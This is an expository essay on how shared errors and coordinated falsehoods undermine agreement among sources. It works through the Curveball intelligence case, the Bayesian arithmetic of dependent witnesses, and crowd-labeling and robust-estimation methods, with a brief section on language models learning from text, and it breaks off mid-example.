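# Recovering truth when many sources share an error or coordinate a falsehood

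## Why can many agreeing sources all be wrong?

Most of what people know about history, science, politics or each other comes from what someone else said or wrote. Any one source may be mistaken or lying, so people usually consult several. This protects them only when the sources make their mistakes separately. If the sources share a misconception, a method, an informant or a propagandist, each additional source repeats the same mistake, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Intelligence agencies and scientists have both run into this problem, and developers of AI systems that learn from very large collections of text now face it too.

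### The informant called Curveball

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence", in a joint National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for producing more. Until then, analysts had written only that Iraq could have such weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stockpiles and no mobile laboratories. According to the presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), the analysts had changed their view largely because of information from one man.

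Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who wanted asylum. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). American officers had access to him only once before March 2004, at a meeting in May 2000. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA circulated almost 100 reports, all from him. Its officers thought their job was only to pass the reports on, and they did not try to vet him. In December 2000 analysts still wrote that "a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By September 2002 the director of the CIA, George Tenet, was presenting the claim to Senate committees with the words "we know".

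Three other people seemed to back Curveball up, with one report each. An asylum seeker described transportable facilities in June 2001 but withdrew the claim in October 2003. A source with ties to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, described mobile laboratories, and the DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But it never recalled his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The third source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The Estimate nevertheless attributed its judgement to multiple sources.

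People inside the CIA were misled too. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service warned a CIA division chief that Curveball might be inventing things. The division chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed other streams of reporting supported the case. He later said he could not imagine that Curveball was "it". On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations Security Council. Prados points out in *The CURVEBALL Affair* that the public did not know this part of the case rested on the direct knowledge of a single agent.

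Some evidence against Curveball had been available since 2001, when satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile trailers supposedly took. Analysts set the images aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. After the war, investigators found that two captured trailers, which the CIA had taken for his laboratories, almost certainly made hydrogen. His former supervisors told them that he had lost his job in 1995, the year in which he claimed the secret programme began. He had also described a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. When CIA officers finally questioned him, he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reporting in May 2004. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, CIA analysts who argued for admitting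 the mistake lost their jobs.

### Testimony, error and independence

Testimony is what someone asserts, in speech or text, taken as evidence that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* contrasts C. A. J. Coady's account, on which a person testifies only if he has the competence or authority to state the matter truly, with Elizabeth Fricker's, which sets no such condition. On Coady's account, Curveball arguably did not testify, because he lacked the access he claimed. Fricker's broader sense is more useful here because a hearer cannot tell in advance which speakers are competent.

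The content of non-testimonial evidence, such as a measurement, an experiment or a checked proof, depends on the world or on logic, not on what anyone says. The satellite image of the wall is an example. Analysts still had to interpret it, and they did so badly, but nobody's wish for asylum could affect whether the wall was there.

Testimony is hard to check with more testimony. Coady raised this problem against philosophers who hold that a hearer needs grounds for thinking testimony reliable in general. To confirm what Alice said, a hearer may ask Bill. But Bill's word needs confirming too, so the hearer asks Carly, and the chain either runs on forever or comes back to Alice. Those who defend a narrower requirement reply that a hearer only needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this subject, and that ordinary evidence can provide them. For example, a hearer can check a friend's claim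 to have a new puppy by visiting him. Other philosophers deny that a hearer needs positive grounds at all, as long as nothing tells against the speaker. Whichever view is right, a visit provides a check that a second friend's assurance would not, because it doesn't rely on more testimony.

How much extra sources help depends on the kind of error they make. Suppose ten people measure the length of a room. If each reads the tape a little carelessly, some results will be too long and others too short, but these random errors will mostly cancel out, so the average will be close to the truth. If they all use the same tape and its first ten centimetres are missing, every result will be about ten centimetres too long, and averaging even a thousand measurements won't correct it. This is a shared error, a mistake that many sources make in the same direction because it has a common cause.

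Sources without such a common cause are called conditionally independent, which means that once you know the truth, one source's report gives you no further information about another's. Good witnesses still agree far more often than they would by chance, because they are all responding to the same facts, but if they are conditionally independent, this is the only reason they agree. The truth itself is usually a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that has to be inferred from what people do observe. In 2001, analysts could observe the reports but had to infer whether the laboratories existed.

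### What ten witnesses are worth

Odds make the difference easy to calculate. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. A piece of evidence changes the odds through its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

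If a witness answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, she says yes with probability 0.7 when a claim is true and 0.3 when it is false. Her yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and raises even odds that the claim is true to 7 to 3.

Now suppose ten such witnesses all say yes. If they are conditionally independent, we can multiply their probabilities. Ten yeses have probability 0.7^10, about 2.8%, if the claim is true and 0.3^10, about six in a million, if it is false. The ratio is (7/3)^10, or roughly 4,800 to 1, which is close to proof even though each witness is mediocre.

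Suppose, however, that only one of the ten knows anything, and the other nine repeat what she told them. Once she has said yes, nine more yeses are certain, whether the claim is true or false. They contribute a factor of 1 each, and the likelihood ratio for all ten is 7/3. How much this matters depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with:

| Odds before any witness speaks | Probability after ten independent witnesses agree | Probability after ten people repeat one witness |
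|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99.98% | 70% |
| 1 to 100 | 98% | 2.3% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 83% | 0.2% |

An inquirer hears the same ten yeses in both cases, and often does not know which case she is in. Even a slight suspicion is expensive. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that all ten are repeating one witness, and that this chance is the same whether the claim is true or false, the ratio drops from about 4,800 to about 12. Ten independent witnesses almost never agree on something false, whereas one mistaken witness with nine repeaters does so 30% of the time. So if the claim is false and all ten affirm it, repetition is nearly always the reason. (Sources that are only partly dependent fall in between, and there is a limit to what adding more of them can achieve.)

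The same arithmetic applies to Curveball. His hundred reports counted as roughly one source's testimony, and their weight depended on how much more likely he was to tell this story if the laboratories existed than if they did not. The CIA later supposed that he lied to get permanent asylum, a motive he would have had in either case. In December 2002 a CIA group chief made what amounts to a likelihood-ratio argument against the supposed corroboration. She said it established that Curveball had been to the places he described, but not that he knew of any weapons work there. An honest informant and one who made up his story could both have passed that test.

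The analysts also misjudged the odds when they reasoned about concealment. Seeing the trailers at a site would have made the claim more probable, so failing to see them should have made it less probable, if only slightly. Yet a CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the production units were well hidden. The WMD Commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that finding nothing was some evidence that there was nothing to find.

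### Four routes to a shared error

Sources can make the same error because of a shared misconception, a shared method or dataset, copying, or coordination. All four occurred in the Iraq case.

People can share a misconception without ever having met. After the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. They reasonably suspected that Iraq was still hiding weapons, and eventually came to assume it. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most of the agencies concluded that they were for enriching uranium, even though the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Much of the agencies' agreement came from what they already believed.

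A shared method can mislead people who start from different beliefs. CIA analysts believed Curveball because his descriptions were detailed and technically accurate. A second foreign intelligence service had doubts about him but was inclined to believe much of his reporting for the same reason. However, a test of technical plausibility mostly measures whether the speaker understands the technology, and Curveball was a chemical engineer. Any number of services could have applied the test and reached the same wrong conclusion. A shared dataset can also mislead several teams if its records are faulty, however different their analyses.

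Copying, as with the nine repeaters, is often hard to see from outside. The second foreign service was also receiving Curveball's reports, so its official backing added an opinion about him but no new witness. A copy can also stay in use after someone discredits the original, as the fabricated report that came back into use in July 2002 shows. Each step can also introduce errors. British assessments relied on a source whom the Secret Intelligence Service could not question directly. The official Butler review, as quoted in The Independent's *How 'patchy' intelligence became proof Saddam possessed WMD*, found that his information, if correctly reported, would not have fitted the judgement that Iraq had stocks from recent production.

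A coordinated falsehood is a false claim that several sources spread by design, often while appearing to be independent. Coordination is in principle the most worrying of the four routes, because whoever organises the falsehood also decides how many sources will repeat it and how unconnected they will seem. The CIA concluded that the Iraqi National Congress had "directed" one defector, who told of a possible new nuclear facility, to supply information to American intelligence. The commission judged the effect on the overall assessments negligible. Despite speculation at the time, the CIA found no evidence that the exile group or anyone else was behind Curveball. He appears to have been a lone fabricator, and the agencies themselves turned his single account into many.

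### Learning about the world from text

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots, first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. To do this well, it has to predict what people write even when they are wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose training data includes the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". The sentence shows only that somebody wrote it, since the writer may have been lying, mistaken or guessing.

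The problem is harder for a world model, meaning a learned model that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. Its training text records communication acts, which are events in which a certain source asserted a certain claim. The truth of each claim is latent, so the model has to infer it. A builder who treats a thousand pages as a thousand independent witnesses may count the same evidence many times, because the builder doesn't know how many of the pages go back to one press release, textbook or campaign.

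Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements are instead of imitating what people say. Their design would treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements, with the truth of X as one possible cause of the writing and the author's intentions as another. This separation is a sensible start, but the system still needs evidence about whether X is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper on the same design, acknowledges the worry that most training data outside mathematics and formal science consists of communication acts. It relies on scientific data, such as replicated measurements and verified proofs, to provide a more direct signal of truth. In the Iraq case, the more direct evidence was a photograph of a wall, which the analysts had for about two years before they took it seriously.

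## How much is each further agreeing source worth?

Real sources are seldom fully independent or exact copies of one another. Two economists who forecast inflation read the same official statistics but weigh them differently, so their errors overlap only in part. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what such sources are worth to a decision-maker. They showed that a group of dependent sources gives the same information as some smaller number of independent ones, the effective number of sources. They also showed that the upper limits on the group's precision tend to be "remarkably low".

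### Averaging estimates of a quantity

Suppose n people each estimate the length of a room. Each person's errors average zero in the long run and have variance σ² (the average squared error). Any two people's errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

To find the variance of the average of all n estimates, we first add up the errors. The variance of the sum contains n terms of σ², one for each person, and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by n² gives:

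variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If k people made independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/k. The effective number is the k that makes these two variances equal:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. They use it because ten people from one neighbourhood tell a pollster less about a country than ten people from all over it.

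The variance of the average can also be written as rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n. If everyone shares a tape measure that may be slightly too long or too short, the first term comes from the tape's error and the second from careless reading. Adding people shrinks only the second term, so the effective number of independent sources never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation of errors (r) | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000 sources | Ceiling (1/r) |
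|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When r is 0.5, the second source adds a third of an independent source, the third adds a sixth, and the tenth adds less than a fiftieth.

Correlations among human experts can be higher than that. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists earlier studies with correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. It also describes a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* received the same five pieces of information and forecast the magazine's advertising sales. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, the thirteen were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters.

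This may undervalue them, however, because the 0.60 is a correlation between forecasts, and the formula requires the correlation between errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they respond to the same facts, so their forecasts can be highly correlated even when their errors are not. Estimating the correlation between errors requires comparing the forecasts with what happened.

The formula also requires all sources to be equally precise and every pair to be equally correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that the 1/r bound does not always hold for other patterns of dependence. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, agreed that a further correlated expert usually adds very little, but showed that Clemen and Winkler's general formula gives bizarre results in extreme cases. For example, if one source's error is always exactly twice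 another's, doubling the more accurate source's estimate and subtracting the other's gives the exact truth, even though the errors are perfectly correlated. Nobody knows the errors of real sources well enough to rely on this method.

### Yes-or-no claims

Many disputed claims are yes-or-no questions rather than quantities to be averaged, and for these the limit takes a different form. Suppose that witnesses are right 70% of the time. On one question in ten, they all repeat a single witness, and on the rest they answer independently. Any two witnesses' errors then have a correlation of 0.1, so under the 1/r ceiling a crowd of any size would be worth at most ten independent witnesses. Ten independent witnesses of this quality reach the right majority about 90% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. But a very large crowd is right about 97% of the time, because its majority is almost always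 right when its members answer independently and right 70% of the time when they copy.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses the same arrangement to show that 1/r alone does not limit how much a majority can gain. However large the crowd becomes, though, it will still be wrong 3% of the time. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), which models groups of AI agents in this way, also finds that the group's error cannot fall below a certain level.

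A ceiling on the likelihood ratio follows from the same reasoning. Let c be the probability that a consensus forms regardless of the truth, for example because everyone relies on one faulty dataset. In that case it favours the claim with probability s. Otherwise the consensus tracks the truth, and at best it does so perfectly. If the claim is true, a consensus in its favour then has a probability of at most (1 − c) + cs. If the claim is false, the probability is at least cs, because this route to agreement remains open. Therefore:

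likelihood ratio of a consensus ≤ (1 − c + cs) / (cs)

If c is 0.05 and s is 0.5, the ceiling on the likelihood ratio is 0.975/0.025, or 39, however many sources agree. Such a consensus can raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 97.5%, but it can raise a claim that started at odds of 1 to 100 only to about 28%. By comparison, ten fully independent witnesses who were each right 70% of the time had a likelihood ratio of about 4,800.

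The value of s matters as much as c:

| Chance that the consensus ignores the truth (c) | It would favour this claim 1% of the time (s = 0.01) | Half the time (s = 0.5) | Always (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 401 | 9 | 5 |
| 5% | 1,901 | 39 | 20 |
| 1% | 9,901 | 199 | 100 |

The first column of ceilings applies when a shared mistake could have produced any of a hundred answers, as with an exact date or a long number, so agreement on one particular answer is hard to explain as an accident. In a coordinated falsehood, somebody chooses the claim and has the sources repeat it, so s is close to 1 and the ceiling falls to about 1/c. Specific details that would be strong evidence from people who had never met are much weaker evidence if they could have come from the same script.

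Sources that don't copy one another can still be dependent enough to make their agreement misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. Each adviser's answer depended partly on a random factor common to the whole panel. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. This happened about once in 2,000 questions when the factors underlying their answers had a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 66 when the correlation was 0.5.

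### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the cases so far, further agreement has added less and less. It can also count against a claim, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true*. Their example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a laboratory test for it is right 70% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element during production. Half of these contaminated pots are British, and they test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

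Suppose that every test comes back positive. The results below follow from their numbers:

| Positive tests in a row | Probability that the pot is British, ignoring contamination | Probability that the pot is British | Probability that the pot is contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90% | 20% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 62% | 75% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 51% | 97% |

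Confidence that the pot is British peaks at five positive tests, then falls back towards its starting point of 50%. The test is unreliable, so an uncontaminated British pot should sometimes test negative. Such a pot would test positive ten times in a row only 2.8% of the time, compared with 35% for a contaminated pot. Each additional positive therefore makes contamination more likely, and a contaminated pot's results have no bearing on where it was made.

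A few negative results would therefore make it more likely that the pot is British. If eight of ten tests were positive, the probability would be 98.6%, compared with 90% if all ten were. We would expect two negatives from a test with this error rate, but a contaminated pot would rarely produce them.

Gunn and colleagues applied the same model to police identity parades, in which witnesses try to pick the perpetrator out of a line of people. They took their error rates from an earlier experiment with staged crimes. When the perpetrator was present, 48% of witnesses failed to identify him. When he was absent, 80% chose somebody. If those choices are spread evenly over six people, an innocent suspect has about a 13% chance of being picked. They then assumed that 1% of parades were biased, perhaps because nobody else in the line matched the description, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased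 parade would pick the suspect whether or not he was guilty.

If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen. Even if only one identity parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three.

These results depend on the assumed 90%. If only 60% of witnesses at a biased parade identified the suspect, the same calculation would peak at about 98%. In the model, a parade is either unbiased or severely biased for every witness. In practice, the police might make a mistake with only some witnesses, and bias comes in degrees. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications. They also suspect that bias rates below 1% are too optimistic, and higher rates would make the problem worse.

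They connect the result with an ancient rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. In the researchers' model, requiring at least one dissenter greatly reduces false convictions. However, the Talmud passage they quote gives a different reason, that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding points for the defence. The researchers also chose the behaviour of a biased court arbitrarily, so the model is weak evidence about why the rule existed.

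Confidence does not always fall. It does so in these examples because a failure produces agreement more often than sources do when they work properly and the claim is true. If contaminated pots tested positive only 60% of the time, an unbroken run of positives would point towards an ordinary British pot, and confidence would keep rising. Two other variations change the outcome:

- If 80% of contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80% instead of 50%, because contamination would itself be evidence of origin.
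- If the test still worked on contaminated pots, but less well, confidence would dip and then climb towards certainty as the weaker evidence accumulated.

When the sources never miss a true claim, confidence levels off without falling as more of them agree. Gunn and colleagues give an example from cryptography, which often requires checking that a very large number is prime. The Rabin–Miller test accepts every prime and rejects a non-prime at least 75% of the time, so 64 rounds should let a non-prime through with a probability of at most 2^−128. But a stray memory error could change the program so that it accepts everything. They estimated the chance of this at 2.6 × 10^−13 for a machine that restarts once a month, more than 2^80 times the 2^−128 bound. A prime passes every round, so a long run of passes is never suspicious, but extra rounds cannot lower the risk of a memory fault. Error-correcting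 memory can, because it reduces c.

### Estimating the dependence

These formulas require r or c, which an inquirer usually has little evidence to estimate. Small errors in these estimates matter when there are many sources. A thousand sources are worth a thousand independent ones if r is 0, but only about 48 if r is 0.02.

To estimate r, she needs a record of the sources' past errors on questions whose answers later became known. In *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* (1999), Clemen and Winkler note that experts are especially valuable where hard data are scarce, but those fields also have few known answers to score the experts against. She could instead ask people to judge the dependence. In experiments by Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, reported in *Assessing dependence* (2000), direct estimates of a correlation varied less than estimates derived in other ways,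 and training helped somewhat. However, judges whose estimates vary little may still all be wrong.

Measuring how far sources share errors can improve estimates where records exist. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study in a large database at TU Delft. Where the experts' judgements were correlated, methods that allowed for this produced better forecasts. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested a similar approach on AI agents that each extracted information from the same noisy source. It estimated the shared error from one set of cases and used that estimate to predict how much extra reports would help in 300 others. The predictions matched the results for every group size tested, whereas the assumption of independent errors failed with as few as two reports. The approach worked because there were separate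 cases on which to measure the errors.

Estimating c is harder because it concerns rare failures of a whole group. A thousand sources that agree on one question give only one observation of whether their consensus is right. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of comparable consensuses are wrong, an inquirer would need to check about 300 and find them all correct. Showing that c is below 1% takes more checks, because a consensus that ignores the truth can still be right by luck. If s is 0.5, this happens half the time, so she would need about 600.

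If she is uncertain about c, the ceiling depends mostly on the higher values she considers plausible. Suppose she thinks c is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, with s at 0.5. The ceilings for these two values are 1,999 and 19, but she should use about 39, because she has to average the probabilities of a false consensus before taking the ratio. More agreement on the same question will not rule out the higher value of c.

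Past consensuses can help estimate c only if somebody has checked them by means that do not share the sources' errors. Any undiscovered shared error counts as a success, so estimates of c from this record will tend to be too low.

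## Can truth be identified from testimony alone?

Testimony alone cannot settle what is true. Researchers have built many algorithms that use sources' reports on thousands of questions to work out which sources deserve trust, without checking any source independently. Some work well on real data, but each depends on an assumption about how sources go wrong.

### Two worlds with the same reports

Imagine two versions of an island where people disagree about whether a certain berry is poisonous. In the first, the berry is poisonous, and 70% of the islanders say so, each judging separately and imperfectly. In the second, the berry is harmless, but an old story has convinced 70% of them that it is poisonous. An inquirer would hear the same mix of answers in both versions, however many islanders she asked.

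A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it. A large enough poll of islanders identifies the share who believe a berry is poisonous, but it doesn't identify whether they are right if every possible set of reports is as probable when the berry is safe as when it is poisonous. The reports then have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave a listener's odds unchanged. A better algorithm cannot help, since it would receive the same reports in both cases, return the same answer and be wrong in one of them.

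The argument requires the testimony to be exactly the same in both worlds. If the story would have convinced only 60% of the islanders, the inquirer could tell the worlds apart with a large poll, but only if she already knew that 70% would believe in a real poison and 60% in an imaginary one. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, point out that 60% support for an answer does not show it is right, because 80% might have supported it if it were right.

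Other kinds of testimony, such as accounts from people who ate the berry, make the second world less plausible, because those people would have to be wrong too. She can reasonably give it low odds, but those odds depend on what she already believes about how people come to be wrong. A learner that prefers simple explanations would rely on a similar assumption.

### Turning a model of raters upside down

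In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published what became the standard model for combining raters of unknown quality. Many raters answer the same yes-or-no questions, and nobody has an answer key. Each claim is true with some probability π. Each rater has a sensitivity, which is her probability of saying yes when a claim is true, and a specificity, which is her probability of saying no when it is false. The raters are conditionally independent. For a single claim, therefore:

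probability of the raters' answers = π × (probability of those answers if the claim is true) + (1 − π) × (probability of those answers if it is false)

Each of the two probabilities in brackets is a product with one factor for each rater. To fit the model, a statistician looks for the values of π, the sensitivities and the specificities that make the observed answers most probable.

Suppose that 60% of claims are true and that three raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. All three say yes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about 30.5%. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" makes 40% of claims true and the raters right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The formula then has the same two terms in the opposite order, so the probability is still about 30.5%. The same holds for every other combination of answers, however many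 claims the raters judge.

Apart from this reversal, an inquirer can work out how accurate the raters are from how often they agree. Define a rater's edge as how often she is right minus how often she is wrong. The three raters have edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. For any two raters, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their edges, and an inquirer can measure this difference without knowing the correct answers. It is 0.48 for the first and second raters, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.24 for the second and third. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the first rater's edge. Her edge is therefore either 0.8 or −0.8, and an inquirer cannot tell which from the agreement rates.

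Statisticians call this label switching. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) notes that the likelihood has two peaks, so a fitting procedure can end up on either. The usual remedy is to assume that raters are mostly right. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) did this by starting the search with annotators assumed to nearly always give the correct label. This is sensible for people labeling photographs of dogs, but it assumes what is in doubt when the sources may share an error.

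A shared source of error is harder to rule out than the upside-down world, where everybody is usually wrong. Suppose the three raters know nothing at first hand and only recall what one textbook says, each with her own lapses of memory. Given the textbook's answer, their lapses are independent, so the model fits perfectly with the textbook in place of the truth. If the first rater remembers the book correctly 90% of the time, her estimated accuracy will be 90%, however accurate the book is. The raters' answers would be equally probable whether the book were right about 95% of the claims, half of them, or any other share.

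### When sources gain by agreeing

Unlike the sources discussed so far, people who label data for money have a reason to care how they are judged, because employers drop workers who seem unreliable. In *Crowd & Prejudice*, Della Penna and Reid (2012) asked what happens when an employer judges workers' reliability by how well they agree with one another. In their example, a professor has teaching assistants grade exams and grades none herself. If the assistants expect a reward for agreeing, and each suspects the others of favouring neat handwriting, even an assistant who understands the subject has a reason to favour it too.

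In Della Penna and Reid's model, some workers are informed, meaning that they receive a signal about the true label, and others are not. All of them have access to a "prejudice", which carries no information about the truth. The employer uses a mechanism, a method that takes in the reports and picks out the workers it classes as informed and truthful. Every worker wants to be picked. Della Penna and Reid consider all mechanisms that succeed when most workers are informed and truthful and the uninformed guess at random.

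They describe three equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that no worker can improve on by changing only her own behaviour:

- Everyone guesses at random. This is fragile, since two workers who switch to the prejudice are enough to draw the others after them.
- Informed workers report what they know and the rest guess, in which case the mechanism works.
- Everyone reports the prejudice. A worker who expects this from the others is most likely to match them by doing the same, even if she knows the right label.

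The impossibility result follows in four steps:

1. Take a situation in which every worker is informed and truthful. A successful mechanism must pick all of them.
2. Take a second situation in which every worker reports the prejudice, and let the prejudice have the same distribution as the true labels had in the first.
3. The mechanism receives the same reports in both situations, so it must make the same choice.
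4. If it picks everyone, it fails in the second situation. If it leaves anyone out, it fails in the first.

This adds a motive to the two-worlds argument. Della Penna and Reid argue that rewarding agreement gives workers a reason to agree on something other than the truth, so using the method makes its assumption false. This is their reply to the possible objection that any statistical method fails when its assumptions are false.

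Della Penna and Reid's proof covers mechanisms that use only the reports. But their setting also makes the overall frequency of each true label common knowledge and requires the prejudice to have a different frequency. An employer could sometimes detect the prejudice by using this knowledge, which does not come from the reports. For example, if she knows that half the exams deserve to pass and the assistants pass nine in ten, she can tell that something is wrong. Della Penna and Reid did not run an experiment to find out how often real workers settle on the prejudice.

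They show two ways to break the tie. One uses gold data, a sample of items whose true labels the employer knows. Workers who follow the prejudice will contradict some of these labels, so the employer can identify them. She can then judge other workers by how well they match those she has already checked, and continue until she has covered everyone, as long as enough of their items overlap. Informed workers then do best by telling the truth.

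The other way is to know the prejudice itself. In another of their examples, workers translating a foreign word may choose whatever sounds similar in their own language. An employer who knows this can look for workers who choose the similar-sounding word nearly every time, even if she doesn't speak the foreign language. Similarly, someone who obtains the script of a propaganda campaign can identify the accounts that follow it without knowing whether any of its claims are true. She can then disregard those accounts' agreement, though this doesn't show that what they say is false.

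### An honest minority and a short list

A simple safeguard is to assume that most sources are honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows what can happen without this assumption. Suppose that 300 people rate 1,000 restaurants. A hundred are honest, and they roughly agree because they are rating the same food. An organiser controls the other 200 and splits them into two equal teams. Each team copies the honest raters' pattern of scores, including the amount of random disagreement, but assigns the scores to different restaurants. The result is three equally large and equally consistent groups, and no analysis of the ratings can reveal which one is honest.

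The inquirer can break the tie by eating at a few of the restaurants herself. If at least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, they form a cluster, and at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. Here α is one third, so she needs to compare only three clusters with her own judgements. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the number of restaurants she must visit does not grow with the number on the list. Their guarantee holds however the unreliable raters collude, provided that the reliable ones make independent errors and rank restaurants roughly as she would.

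Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, reached a similar conclusion in the Dawid–Skene setting. Their algorithm uses agreement rates to split annotators into two groups, but it can identify the honest group only if the inquirer trusts one annotator or assumes that most are honest. In simulations with 60 annotators and 5,000 items, one trusted annotator was enough to beat the rival methods at most proportions of adversaries. When adversaries answered like ordinary annotators on most items and lied together on only a few, the algorithm put everyone in one group. A trusted annotator who shares the honest group's misconceptions would not help correct them.

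Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, turned this into a general theory. They suppose that a fraction α of the data comes from the distribution of interest and assume nothing about the rest, which an adversary may have chosen. If α is one half, the fake data can be a shifted copy of the real data, and no method can tell which is real. They therefore settle for list-decodable learning, an idea they credit to earlier work, in which an algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees only that at least one is close to the truth.

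A short list of candidates is possible because fake data that resemble the honest data can shift the estimate only slightly, while fake data that differ from them form a separate cluster and add another candidate to the list. If a fifth of the data is honest, each candidate needs the support of about a fifth of the data, so there is room for roughly five. An inquirer can then choose among them using a few verified facts.

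How useful the list is depends on the question. For a single yes-or-no claim, it would contain "yes" and "no", which she already knew were the possible answers. But if each source answers a hundred yes-or-no questions, there are 2^100 possible answer sheets, about 10^30, and narrowing them to five would be very useful.

Greater accuracy also requires a longer list. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) studied how to find the centre of honest data that follow a bell curve in many dimensions. They proved that the shortest possible list has about exp(log²(1/α)/ε²) candidates, ignoring constants, where ε is the error of the best candidate. Halving the error quadruples the logarithm of the list's length, so a list of 10 would become a list of about 10,000. They also gave an algorithm that produces lists of this length.

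None of these guarantees covers an error that the honest sources share. In the theory, the right answer is the centre of the honest data. If every honest source used the short tape measure, one answer on the list will be close to the length measured with that tape, but the actual length may not be on the list.

### Asking people what others will say

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) reports that when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, the majority often says yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to recover the right answer from such a crowd. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted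 on average.

In an example with numbers from McCoy and Prelec's paper, it is common knowledge that 80% of people would have information pointing to Philadelphia if it were the capital, and 70% would even if it were not, because the city is famous. Everyone considers the two possibilities equally likely before consulting their own information. Someone whose information points to Philadelphia then thinks it is the capital with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, and votes yes. She expects about 75% of people to vote yes, a figure between 70% and 80% because she is unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital. Someone whose information points the other way votes no and expects 74% to vote yes.

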